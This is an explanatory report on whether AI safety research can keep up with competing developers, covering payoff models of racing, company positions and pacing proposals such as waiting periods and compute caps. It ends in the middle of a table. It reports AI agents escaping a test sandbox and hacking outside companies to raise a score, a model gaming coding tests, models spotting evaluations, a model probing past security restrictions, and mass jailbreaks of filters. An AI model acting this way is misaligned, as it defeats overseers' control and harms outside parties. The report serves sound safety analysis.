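# Can AI safety research keep up while developers race?

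## What safety research is and how competition bears on it

AI safety research is work to make AI systems do what people intend, to detect when they do not, and to limit the harm when they fail. Alignment is the part that aims to give a system the goals and behavior its developers intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. The companies that build the most powerful systems fund both kinds of research, but they compete mainly on capabilities.

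A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable models of its time. Its lead is how far ahead of the next developer it is in capability, measured in time, and countries have leads in the same sense. Safety research needs time, people and computing power, and a developer that uses these for safety may lose its lead. This raises the question of whether safety research can keep up while developers race, and people who largely agree about the dangers answer it very differently.

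### The kinds of safety research

Training methods shape how a model behaves. The standard one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. This works, but because people like praise, it can also teach a model to flatter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes the example of a user who asks a model's opinion of a haiku about a giraffe. The last line is a syllable too long, but the model calls the poem lovely and doesn't mention the error.

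Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. A large model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular answer just by reading them. A researcher might look for an internal pattern that appears when the model deceives, then watch for that pattern while the model runs. Some frontier developers already use such techniques. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues think it is unclear how often these techniques beat simpler methods (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026).

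Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or bad tendencies. An uplift study measures what a model adds by comparing how well two groups of people do a task such as planning a biological attack, one with the model's help and one without. One problem with testing a model's tendencies is that recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, its output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of alignment.

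Monitoring means watching a system while it works. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second program, the monitor, can read it. Casper and colleagues describe a system that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. A monitor catches that easily. But developers who then train the model until its reasoning shows no sign of cheating risk teaching it to hide the cheating rather than stop.

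Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people who want to use a model to do harm. The simplest kind is a filter that blocks requests for help with a crime. Filters help, but participants in one large competition found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data can hold up better. In one experiment, filtering out text on biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to later retraining on that subject as safeguards added after the main training did.

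All of this safety research overlaps with capabilities research. A method that lets people supervise a very capable system also lets a company build and sell one. Casper and colleagues also warn of "safetywashing", where safety is the stated motive for work that doesn't improve safety on balance. Anyone measuring a company's safety spending has to decide whether to count such work.

Companies, state institutes, universities and non-profits all do safety research. The contributors to the Singapore document came from 13 countries and included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, from the British, Japanese and Korean state institutes, and from universities such as Tsinghua and Oxford. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the research literature, also lists non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR among the field's organizations. The leading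 companies have internal models more capable than any they release, so researchers elsewhere often study older systems.

### Why slowing alone does not pay

Developers who would like to slow down face a collective action problem. Each may prefer that everyone go slower, but each is worse off if it slows down alone.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If they move at the same pace, they split it evenly. If one races while the other goes slowly, the racer takes 90 and the other takes 10. Racing leaves less time for safety research, so it raises the chance of a disaster in which both get nothing. That chance is 10% if both go slowly, 30% if one races, and 40% if both race. Each developer's expected payoff is its share times the chance of avoiding disaster.

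| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A 45, B 45 | A 7, B 63 |
| A races | A 63, B 7 | A 30, B 30 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 45 by going slowly too and 63 by racing. If B races, A gets 7 by going slowly and 30 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. So both race and get 30 each, when they would have got 45 each by both going slowly, and the chance of disaster is 40% instead of 10%.

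In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin (2026) writes that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see themselves as in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

Strictly, though, assurance does not solve a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, A does better by racing even if A is certain that B will go slowly, so only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, would help. Assurance can be enough if racing alone is more dangerous. Suppose a lone racer has only a 45% chance of avoiding disaster. Racing past a slow rival is then worth 40.5, less than the 45 from going slowly together, so each developer would rather go slowly if the other does. Mistrust could still push both into racing, since going slowly against a racer is worth only 4.5,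 but a promise that both could check would now prevent that. With these numbers, assurance becomes enough when a lone racer's chance of avoiding disaster falls below one half. How hard a slowdown is to arrange therefore depends partly on how dangerous the people in charge believe racing to be.

Some developers say that racing is very dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote, "The idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd," in a passage quoted by Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter on the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down unilaterally. Such statements are easy to make, and the companies have financial reasons not to slow down. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations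 above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week after their chief executives called for a slowdown.

The same table applies to countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. The table also leaves out everyone except the two players. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who own no part of either company, so even two developers who cooperated perfectly might go faster than the public would choose.

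Companies can do some safety work without falling behind in the race. Casper and colleagues point to Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but share safety information, and they list AI counterparts, such as filters that keep recipes for biological weapons out of training data. Having that material gives no developer an advantage, so a company can share its filter without helping its rivals get ahead. The dilemma applies to safety work that delays a model or takes computing power from the next one.

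Experts outside the companies also rate the problem as serious. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody added new precautions. Catastrophic harm could mean a financial loss of $100 billion, so this is not a forecast of mass death, and Saeri and colleagues present the figures as a summary of belief rather than measured frequencies. With practical precautions in place, the estimate for competitive dynamics was no longer above 10%, while those for dangerous capabilities and power centralization still were. The experts apparently thought the race would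 be easier to address than some of the risks it might produce.

### What would count as adequate

Safety research keeps up if it is adequate for the systems being developed. It is adequate for systems of a given capability if, before anyone builds or uses one, its developers can show that the risk is acceptably low.

In that definition, "show" requires more than a sincere belief. Other industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the methods for frontier AI are still at an early stage, and there is little guidance on how to use the results of a risk analysis in the argument.

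"Builds or uses" matters because a model can do harm before its release, while its developer is using it internally. Frontier developers use their newest models inside the company first. The paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier work on safety cases for alignment focused on deployment, when a safety case should cover a system's whole life.

Deciding what risk counts as "acceptably low" is the hardest part. Developers currently make that decision themselves, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established way for anyone else to check it before release. More research will not settle how much risk to impose on other people, because that is both a political and a technical question.

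While models were weak, a developer could easily argue that a model was safe because it could not do serious harm even if it tried. That argument is becoming harder to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, still judged that AI systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to raise their score on a security test. People regained control, so the escape was not permanent. But several developers also report that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. For such models, developers have to argue that alignment and safeguards prevent serious harm, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

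Research can fail the standard in two ways, the first of which is that the knowledge does not exist in time. No developer has a method that reliably gives a model the intended goals. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary commercial models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that people need enough time at each stage of development to make the next stage safe. He adds that this remains true even if AI systems do most of the alignment work.

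The other failure is not applying existing knowledge. Casper and colleagues judge that established methods could likely have prevented some of the past year's incidents. Their clearest case is software that produces fake nude images of real people. The science of preventing this is fairly mature, but adoption is lacking.

Competition can leave researchers too little time to find the safety methods they need, and it can lead companies to neglect the methods they already have. These problems need different remedies. A pause would give researchers more time but would do little to make a careless company use existing methods. A law requiring known safeguards would help with that second problem but would do little to help researchers find new methods.

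### The race in late 2026

Martin counts four leading American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Casper and colleagues put the models that anyone can download, including strong Chinese ones, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the frontier. Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads rather than assists rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues, who collected these figures, note that they are hard to compare across companies because each company uses its own measures. People still set the broad direction and make the major decisions, but they see little of the work. Anthropic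 staff read about 50 transcripts of agent activity a week, at most around one in a million.

The end point of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026) covers a June post in which Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet," and added that this outcome was not inevitable. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect AI research without any human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

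Recursive self-improvement would worsen the collective action problem, because a developer whose models build better models could turn a small lead into a lasting one. If a lone racer in the example above took the whole prize instead of 90% of it, the slow developer would get nothing. The chance of avoiding disaster below which racing against a slow rival stops being the better choice would also fall from 50% to 45%.

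### Four views and five questions

One view is that safety research can keep up inside competing companies, because they need reliable products and can use AI systems for safety work as well as for capabilities. Supporters of pacing want the leading companies to slow down by set amounts without halting; Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for this in essays since September 2026. Others want a leading developer to stop advancing and do safety research until its rivals are about to catch up. The most restrictive view is that development must stop, by international agreement, before the research can catch up.

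These views differ on five questions. The first is whether competition crowds out safety work or companies do most of what is useful anyway. The second is how much time the research needs. A few months would fit inside a leader's head start, but decades would require an international halt. The third is how much money, staff and computing power the research needs, and whether it would get them without a race to fund it. The fourth is whether isolating the research, with dangerous models kept in secured facilities, would help or would cut researchers off from the systems and colleagues they depend on. The fifth is whether restraint can hold. A leader can use its lead to slow down if it has the resolve and the lead is long enough to be useful, but pacing and an international halt both fail if one serious rival keeps going.

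## The view that safety research can keep up inside competing companies

People who hold this view think companies can make AI safe while competing to build it. They argue that safety research needs the most capable models, that competition can reward careful companies, and that faults usually show up early enough to fix. Some also think the worst dangers are further off than critics say. Anthropic has relied mostly on the arguments about access and competition, and OpenAI on the argument that developers learn from how people use their models.

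### Access to frontier models

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) warned a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could let many more people carry out a large biological attack. He said he was building the technology anyway because he expected profound benefits and thought that if the United States gave AI up, its adversaries would have it instead. He also argued that a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safety techniques, because "the danger and the solution to the danger are often coupled".

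Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this last argument in more detail that December. He wrote in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need compelling evidence, which Kaplan expected to come only from work on large models. Using someone else's model is not enough, he argued, because interpretability and training experiments require access to its inner workings. Research also has to get into real products, which takes an organization experienced in doing that.

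Capable models can also assist with safety research. People can't give a very capable model enough good feedback by themselves, so Kaplan wanted AI systems to do part of the supervising. In an early example from OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, critiques written by AI helped people notice flaws in a model's answers. OpenAI believes that more intelligent systems can help align even superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but adds that "it's not yet proven". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* explained the company's plan to build an automated AI researcher and work on alignment with it.

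The argument from access is good, but it only shows that safety researchers need frontier models. They could get access to them at a state laboratory, or at a non-profit with a legal right to study a company's systems. Some safety research doesn't need a frontier model. Kaplan describes training traits such as deception into models too weak to be dangerous, so that researchers can study those traits. He also admits to a "difficult trade-off", since safety research could bring dangerous technology sooner.

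### The race to the top

Amodei calls competition that makes companies safer a "race to the top." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives recruiting as an example. When a company adopts a responsible practice, some candidates choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

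Publishing also helps, because rivals can adopt safety methods they read about, and the public can oversee companies better if it has seen detailed analyses of the risks. Amodei stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Companies also have a commercial reason to do some safety research. It improves the product, since customers want a model that does what they ask. About two years after first opening GPT-3 to outside developers, OpenAI wrote that basic safety research significantly benefited the commercial usefulness of its systems.

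Kaplan hoped that company rules could strengthen this incentive. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safety levels loosely modeled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models required stricter safeguards, and if Anthropic couldn't provide them in time, it had to pause training more powerful models. Because the company couldn't build its next product until its safety researchers succeeded, commercial pressure was supposed to direct money and people to their work. Anthropic dropped the binding commitment to pause in February 2026. Amodei told the Senate that legal testing standards could create a similar incentive, with companies racing to be the first able to deploy a powerful system safely. But he also thought that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

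### Which practices have spread

Scaling policies are the best example of a practice that spread. By June 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published them and gave independent researchers access to their frontier systems, though no federal law required either, as Amodei pointed out in remarks covered by CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. OpenAI says its version, the Preparedness Framework, helped inspire safety commitments that 16 developers signed at a global summit. The framework has affected at least one major release. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards.

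A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

It's hard to tell how much of this was due to competition, because governments were pushing in the same direction. Between the two announcements on embedded evaluators, the White House and AI companies reached an accord that, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps. British officials were asking other developers for policies like Anthropic's within weeks of its first one. It's also hard to tell with red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic did early work on it, and seven companies made it a prominent part of their voluntary commitments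 in July 2023, but the White House announced those commitments.

Holding back has not spread in the same way. In 2023 Anthropic had a reputation for being slow and careful, and Axios (2023) noted that it had taken longer than OpenAI and others to release products. Its rivals did not slow down. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, but Altman (2026) calls that worry "misplaced" in *Our principles*. In its 2018 charter, quoted in *Their principles*, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first. The 2026 principles do not include that promise.

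These are only a few cases, but they fit the collective action problem. Companies can adopt the practices that have spread without delaying their next model much, and so far the race to the top has not led rivals to accept the delay of holding back. Most of the evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account of what happened after candidates spoke up.

### The cost of leading

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic gets its rivals to race harder on both. That might be a fair trade if the safety practices at the "top" were good enough, but Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate". He also thinks a company could set a good example from second place. And he worries that job candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic,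 which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits.

Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that a company behind the leader can still pull others up, though with less force. His defense is that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company does this only some of the time.

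Settling this would require knowing how much slower AI would advance without Anthropic and how much less careful its rivals would be, and nobody can observe either. If Anthropic had never existed, many of its researchers and customers would presumably have gone to other developers, so Anthropic could have sped up AI less than its size suggests. But advances in capability spread between companies at least as easily as safety practices do. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one of the company's models, against instructions, posted an improved training method to a public contest in training small language models. Six later record entries cite the post, including one by Anthropic's Claude.

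Success also makes restraint more expensive. *Two Anthropics*, a commentary on the company's strategy, says Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, and argues that the race to the top is "colliding with what the company has actually become". A delay could cost a company of that size billions of dollars in sales, when it would have cost a small laboratory very little.

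### Who sets the rules

Even if rivals copy good practices, the companies still decide for themselves what counts as good. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, thinks this is the basic mistake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he says but points out that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

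Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company they are evaluating, but if they earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

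One reply is that the voluntary rules are a trial run for compulsory ones. In 2023, Kaplan called scaling policies a "prototype and test case" for regulation, and Amodei asked Congress to make safety tests mandatory. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators, among other things. OpenAI's pilot also has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could help with the problem of evaluators looking for jobs.

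Karpf doubts this is enough, because he thinks Amodei has only ever supported regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage over competitors. That charge is difficult to test, since any company will find it easier to follow a law based on what it already does. But his point about enforcement is hard to answer while the rules are voluntary, because a company that invited evaluators in can also ask them to leave.

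### Learning from use

OpenAI's main contribution to this view is iterative deployment: releasing increasingly capable systems in steps and learning from each before the next. This approach depends on gradual progress. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from AI systems that solved toy problems to ones that could change the world. If that were right, today's systems would only be practice for the jump, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for this reason. It now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems, and in that case the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", in OpenAI's words.

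Some of what OpenAI learned this way would have been hard to predict. When it first let outside developers use its language models, people often misused the models in ways other than those it had feared most.

Its latest example, from July 2026, concerns a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested the model before letting some staff use it, but the tests missed some behavior that appeared in use. Earlier models usually stopped when a security restriction blocked them, while this one kept looking for ways around it. It also sometimes took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but added up to something its users would not have approved.

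OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI recreated some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the following weeks.

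This is good evidence that tests before deployment miss important faults and that careful use can reveal them, although OpenAI was evaluating its own model. It is weaker evidence for competing, because the users were OpenAI's own staff and a company that had agreed to stop building larger models could have run the same trial. Faults also don't always stay inside the company, as OpenAI learned when its agents hacked outside companies.

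### Failures that nobody can undo

Learning from failures only works if people can still correct them. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that people will lose this ability. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about superintelligence. They expect that a superintelligent system built with anything like current methods would have the wrong goals and would cause human extinction, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake.

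They also doubt that there would be much time to practice on systems of roughly human ability. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest human professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. Go is much narrower than running a company or a laboratory, and language models have improved more gradually, but the example shows that a system can pass through the human range quickly.

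The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises the related problem that people may not understand a far more capable system well enough to correct it. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, he compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but that doesn't help the family choose a country.

If a model were too dangerous for general use, OpenAI might test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also says iterative deployment is not its only safety strategy. He expects periods in which developers and governments have to solve serious alignment problems together "before proceeding further". This answers part of the objection, but only by accepting that development may sometimes have to stop.

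Conitzer's problem is harder. Kaplan's proposal to have AI systems help with supervision might let people judge work they couldn't follow on their own, but they would need a reason to trust the supervising system. Experience with weaker models gives them some reason, but OpenAI itself calls such lessons "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

### How near the danger is

If a fatal failure is years away, companies have more time to learn from smaller failures. An early issue of the Alignment Newsletter summarized conversations with four optimistic researchers, who expected AI safety to be solved "by default" and thought sudden jumps in capability were fairly unlikely.

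Nicholas Decker, who writes the newsletter *Homo Economicus*, made a stronger claim in November 2026. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), he sees "no realistic path to AI killing us all" for at least three years. He argues that an AI system could not survive without people, because there are nowhere near enough robots to keep power stations and factories running, so a self-interested system would not kill everyone. He also rules out a sudden explosion in capabilities, since each new generation of models has needed exponentially more computing power. He takes two remaining dangers seriously but considers both unlikely: hacking that convinces the great powers they are at war, and people using AI to make biological weapons. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

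Decker concludes that the careful companies should not waste their lead by pausing now. Monitoring and delays cost money, and a company can afford them only if it is ahead and has some market power. If the leaders stopped, less careful companies would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. He also argues that a pause would never end, because nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved. He compares this to language, where people communicate well enough even though nobody can prove that two people mean the same thing by a word.

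The point about robots applies only to systems that try to survive. A system with badly chosen goals might act without regard for its own survival, and so might a person who uses AI to start an epidemic. Better methods weaken the point about computing power, because they let developers do more with the same chips. In 2023 Amodei estimated that the efficiency of training methods was roughly doubling every year. Pistillo and colleagues found that frontier companies expect AI research without any human involvement in 2027 or 2028, both within Decker's three years.

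Decker is right that nobody will prove a system safe with certainty, but few people ask for that. A pause could end when developers had strong enough evidence of safety, just as regulators approve aircraft without proof that they will never crash. The comparison with language also ignores the stakes, since people who misunderstand each other can usually try again, but developers might not be able to after an AI system fails.

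Decker, like Altman, cites GPT-2 as an example of needless caution. The model did turn out to be harmless, but OpenAI couldn't know that in 2019, so its caution could still have been sensible.

### A race to the top at a slower pace

Amodei still defends the race to the top and still thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Since September 2026, however, he has argued that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention "has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He holds this view partly because, he says, progress had become drastically faster since about that summer.

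OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. On November 30, its *People must remain in control of the future* again praised competition, which it said drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But it also proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Both companies still want to compete, but neither now argues that competition alone will leave enough time for safety.

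## The view that leading companies should slow down by set amounts

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. A company that paces still trains and sells new models, but each one arrives later than it could have. Supporters have proposed several ways to do this, and one group estimates that the time gained ranges from a few days to about a year.

People who call for pacing don't all mean the same thing by it. Amodei describes it as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, defines pacing as changing the date at which AI above a given level of capability first exists. A company that made its models much safer without slowing down might meet Amodei's definition but would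 not meet the AI Futures Project's.

### From an open letter to proposed laws

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because society "may need the option to buy time" if automated research gets beyond people's control. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would also like companies to start designing the tools for a slowdown voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

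Amodei went further in September and called on companies to start slowing down, because AI was speeding up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that were no better aligned could take over computers across the internet.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. The same reasoning could justify postponing a slowdown again, since next year's models will be more instructive. The best answer to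 this objection is his worry about the next 6 to 12 months, because models built in that period may also be too dangerous to study safely.

His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step, which Anthropic has already taken, is the only one a company can take alone, and it doesn't slow anything down by itself.

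The heads of the other leading laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of them said how much they would slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

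On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Only the last two principles are mainly about speed. A waiting period would keep new models from immediately helping to build their successors, and the law would block models that reached certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

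Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he thinks obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of the essay, strongly agrees with both points. These positions are some evidence against Sacks's charge, because a company trying to protect itself would want federal law to override the states and limit its liability.

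### Waiting periods

Companies have used AI to improve AI for years, often in mundane ways such as writing code to filter training data. Amodei wants the law to draw a line somewhere between such uses and recursive self-improvement without any human involvement. A company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

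Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of this slowdown, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes how a similar rule could work. A developer regularly saves copies of a model during training. The waiting period for a copy begins when the developer sends an auditor a short fingerprint computed from the exact numbers that make up that copy. For at least 10 days, a minimum that could later rise to 90, staff may use the copy only for safety testing. After that, they can use it for other work inside the company. Changing the model would change the fingerprint, so the developer can't secretly swap in a different version.

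Training continues during the wait. Stopping it, annawang argues, would lead developers to submit fewer copies for testing, and better methods would pile up unused until training resumed. In an emergency, the auditor could release one copy early, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage.

Annawang's rule applies to almost all internal use, while Amodei's applies only to work on future models. Both need a way to decide which models count as new. A company that could compare each model with the one just before it might avoid waiting by making many small improvements. Annawang's rule prevents this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements eventually add up to a new model.

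A waiting period doesn't have to delay sales. The AI Futures Project expects that, with a long enough wait, the public would get a model before its developer began using it for research. Governments and outside researchers would then have more time to react to what the model could do.

### Delayed training runs

Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company plans to use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision.

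A delay like this stops only the training run. Researchers, helped by existing models, keep finding better training methods, and the postponed run benefits from them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project calls this backlog of unused methods a "software overhang" (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). He warns that it could cause a sudden burst of progress once training starts, and that China could steal the methods before then.

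### Compute caps

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains how the AI Futures Project would make one work. The company logs every job that runs on its chips and how many chip-hours it takes. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company publishes the totals, and an outside auditor checks them. Once outsiders trust the figures, the company can promise to stay under a cap, or a law can require it to.

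Larsen and Dean illustrate this with hypothetical figures for how a company might divide its computing power.

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
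| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, capabilities research loses 46 percentage points. Of these, 32 go to customers and only 7 go to research with little effect on capabilities. The company can sell the compute that goes to customers, so the cap costs it less than leaving the chips idle would.

The hard part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, which makes it harder for a company to pass off capabilities research as safety research. But because the two overlap, a strict cap would also restrict some safety research.

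In August the AI Futures Project had suggested a way around this problem. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they published. A company that secretly did capabilities research with the safety share would be using its own computing power to produce results it then had to give to its rivals. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so the project recommended starting with a safety share of around 5%.

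A company could take computing power for safety research from customers instead of from capabilities research. The economist Li Gan models this option in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the model, when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

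That weakens the case for a cap that gives customers most of the freed computing power. But Gan's model also limits how long anything can delay a capability, so it can't show what a long slowdown would achieve. The starting risk is also an assumption, although the comparison changes little when that risk is 25%.

### How much time each measure would gain

The AI Futures Project has used its own model of AI progress to estimate the delay from each measure. The first three estimates below come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and the last comes from Larsen and Dean.

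| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
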